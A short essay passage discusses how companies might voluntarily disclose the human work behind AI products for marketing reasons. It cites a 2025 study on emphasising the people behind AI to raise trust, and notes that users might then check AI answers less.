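Companies may soon disclose some of this information voluntarily because doing so helps them sell their products. In *Consumers Don't Want AI to Seem Human*, Acar, Klesse and colleagues (2025) tell managers that emphasising the people behind an AI can increase acceptance and trust, and can give them a lasting advantage over competitors. Three of these four researchers also ran the experiments on AI coaches. A company that takes their advice would probably mention its doctors and professors before its hourly raters. Users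 would then know more about the human work than they do today, but might check the AI's answers less.
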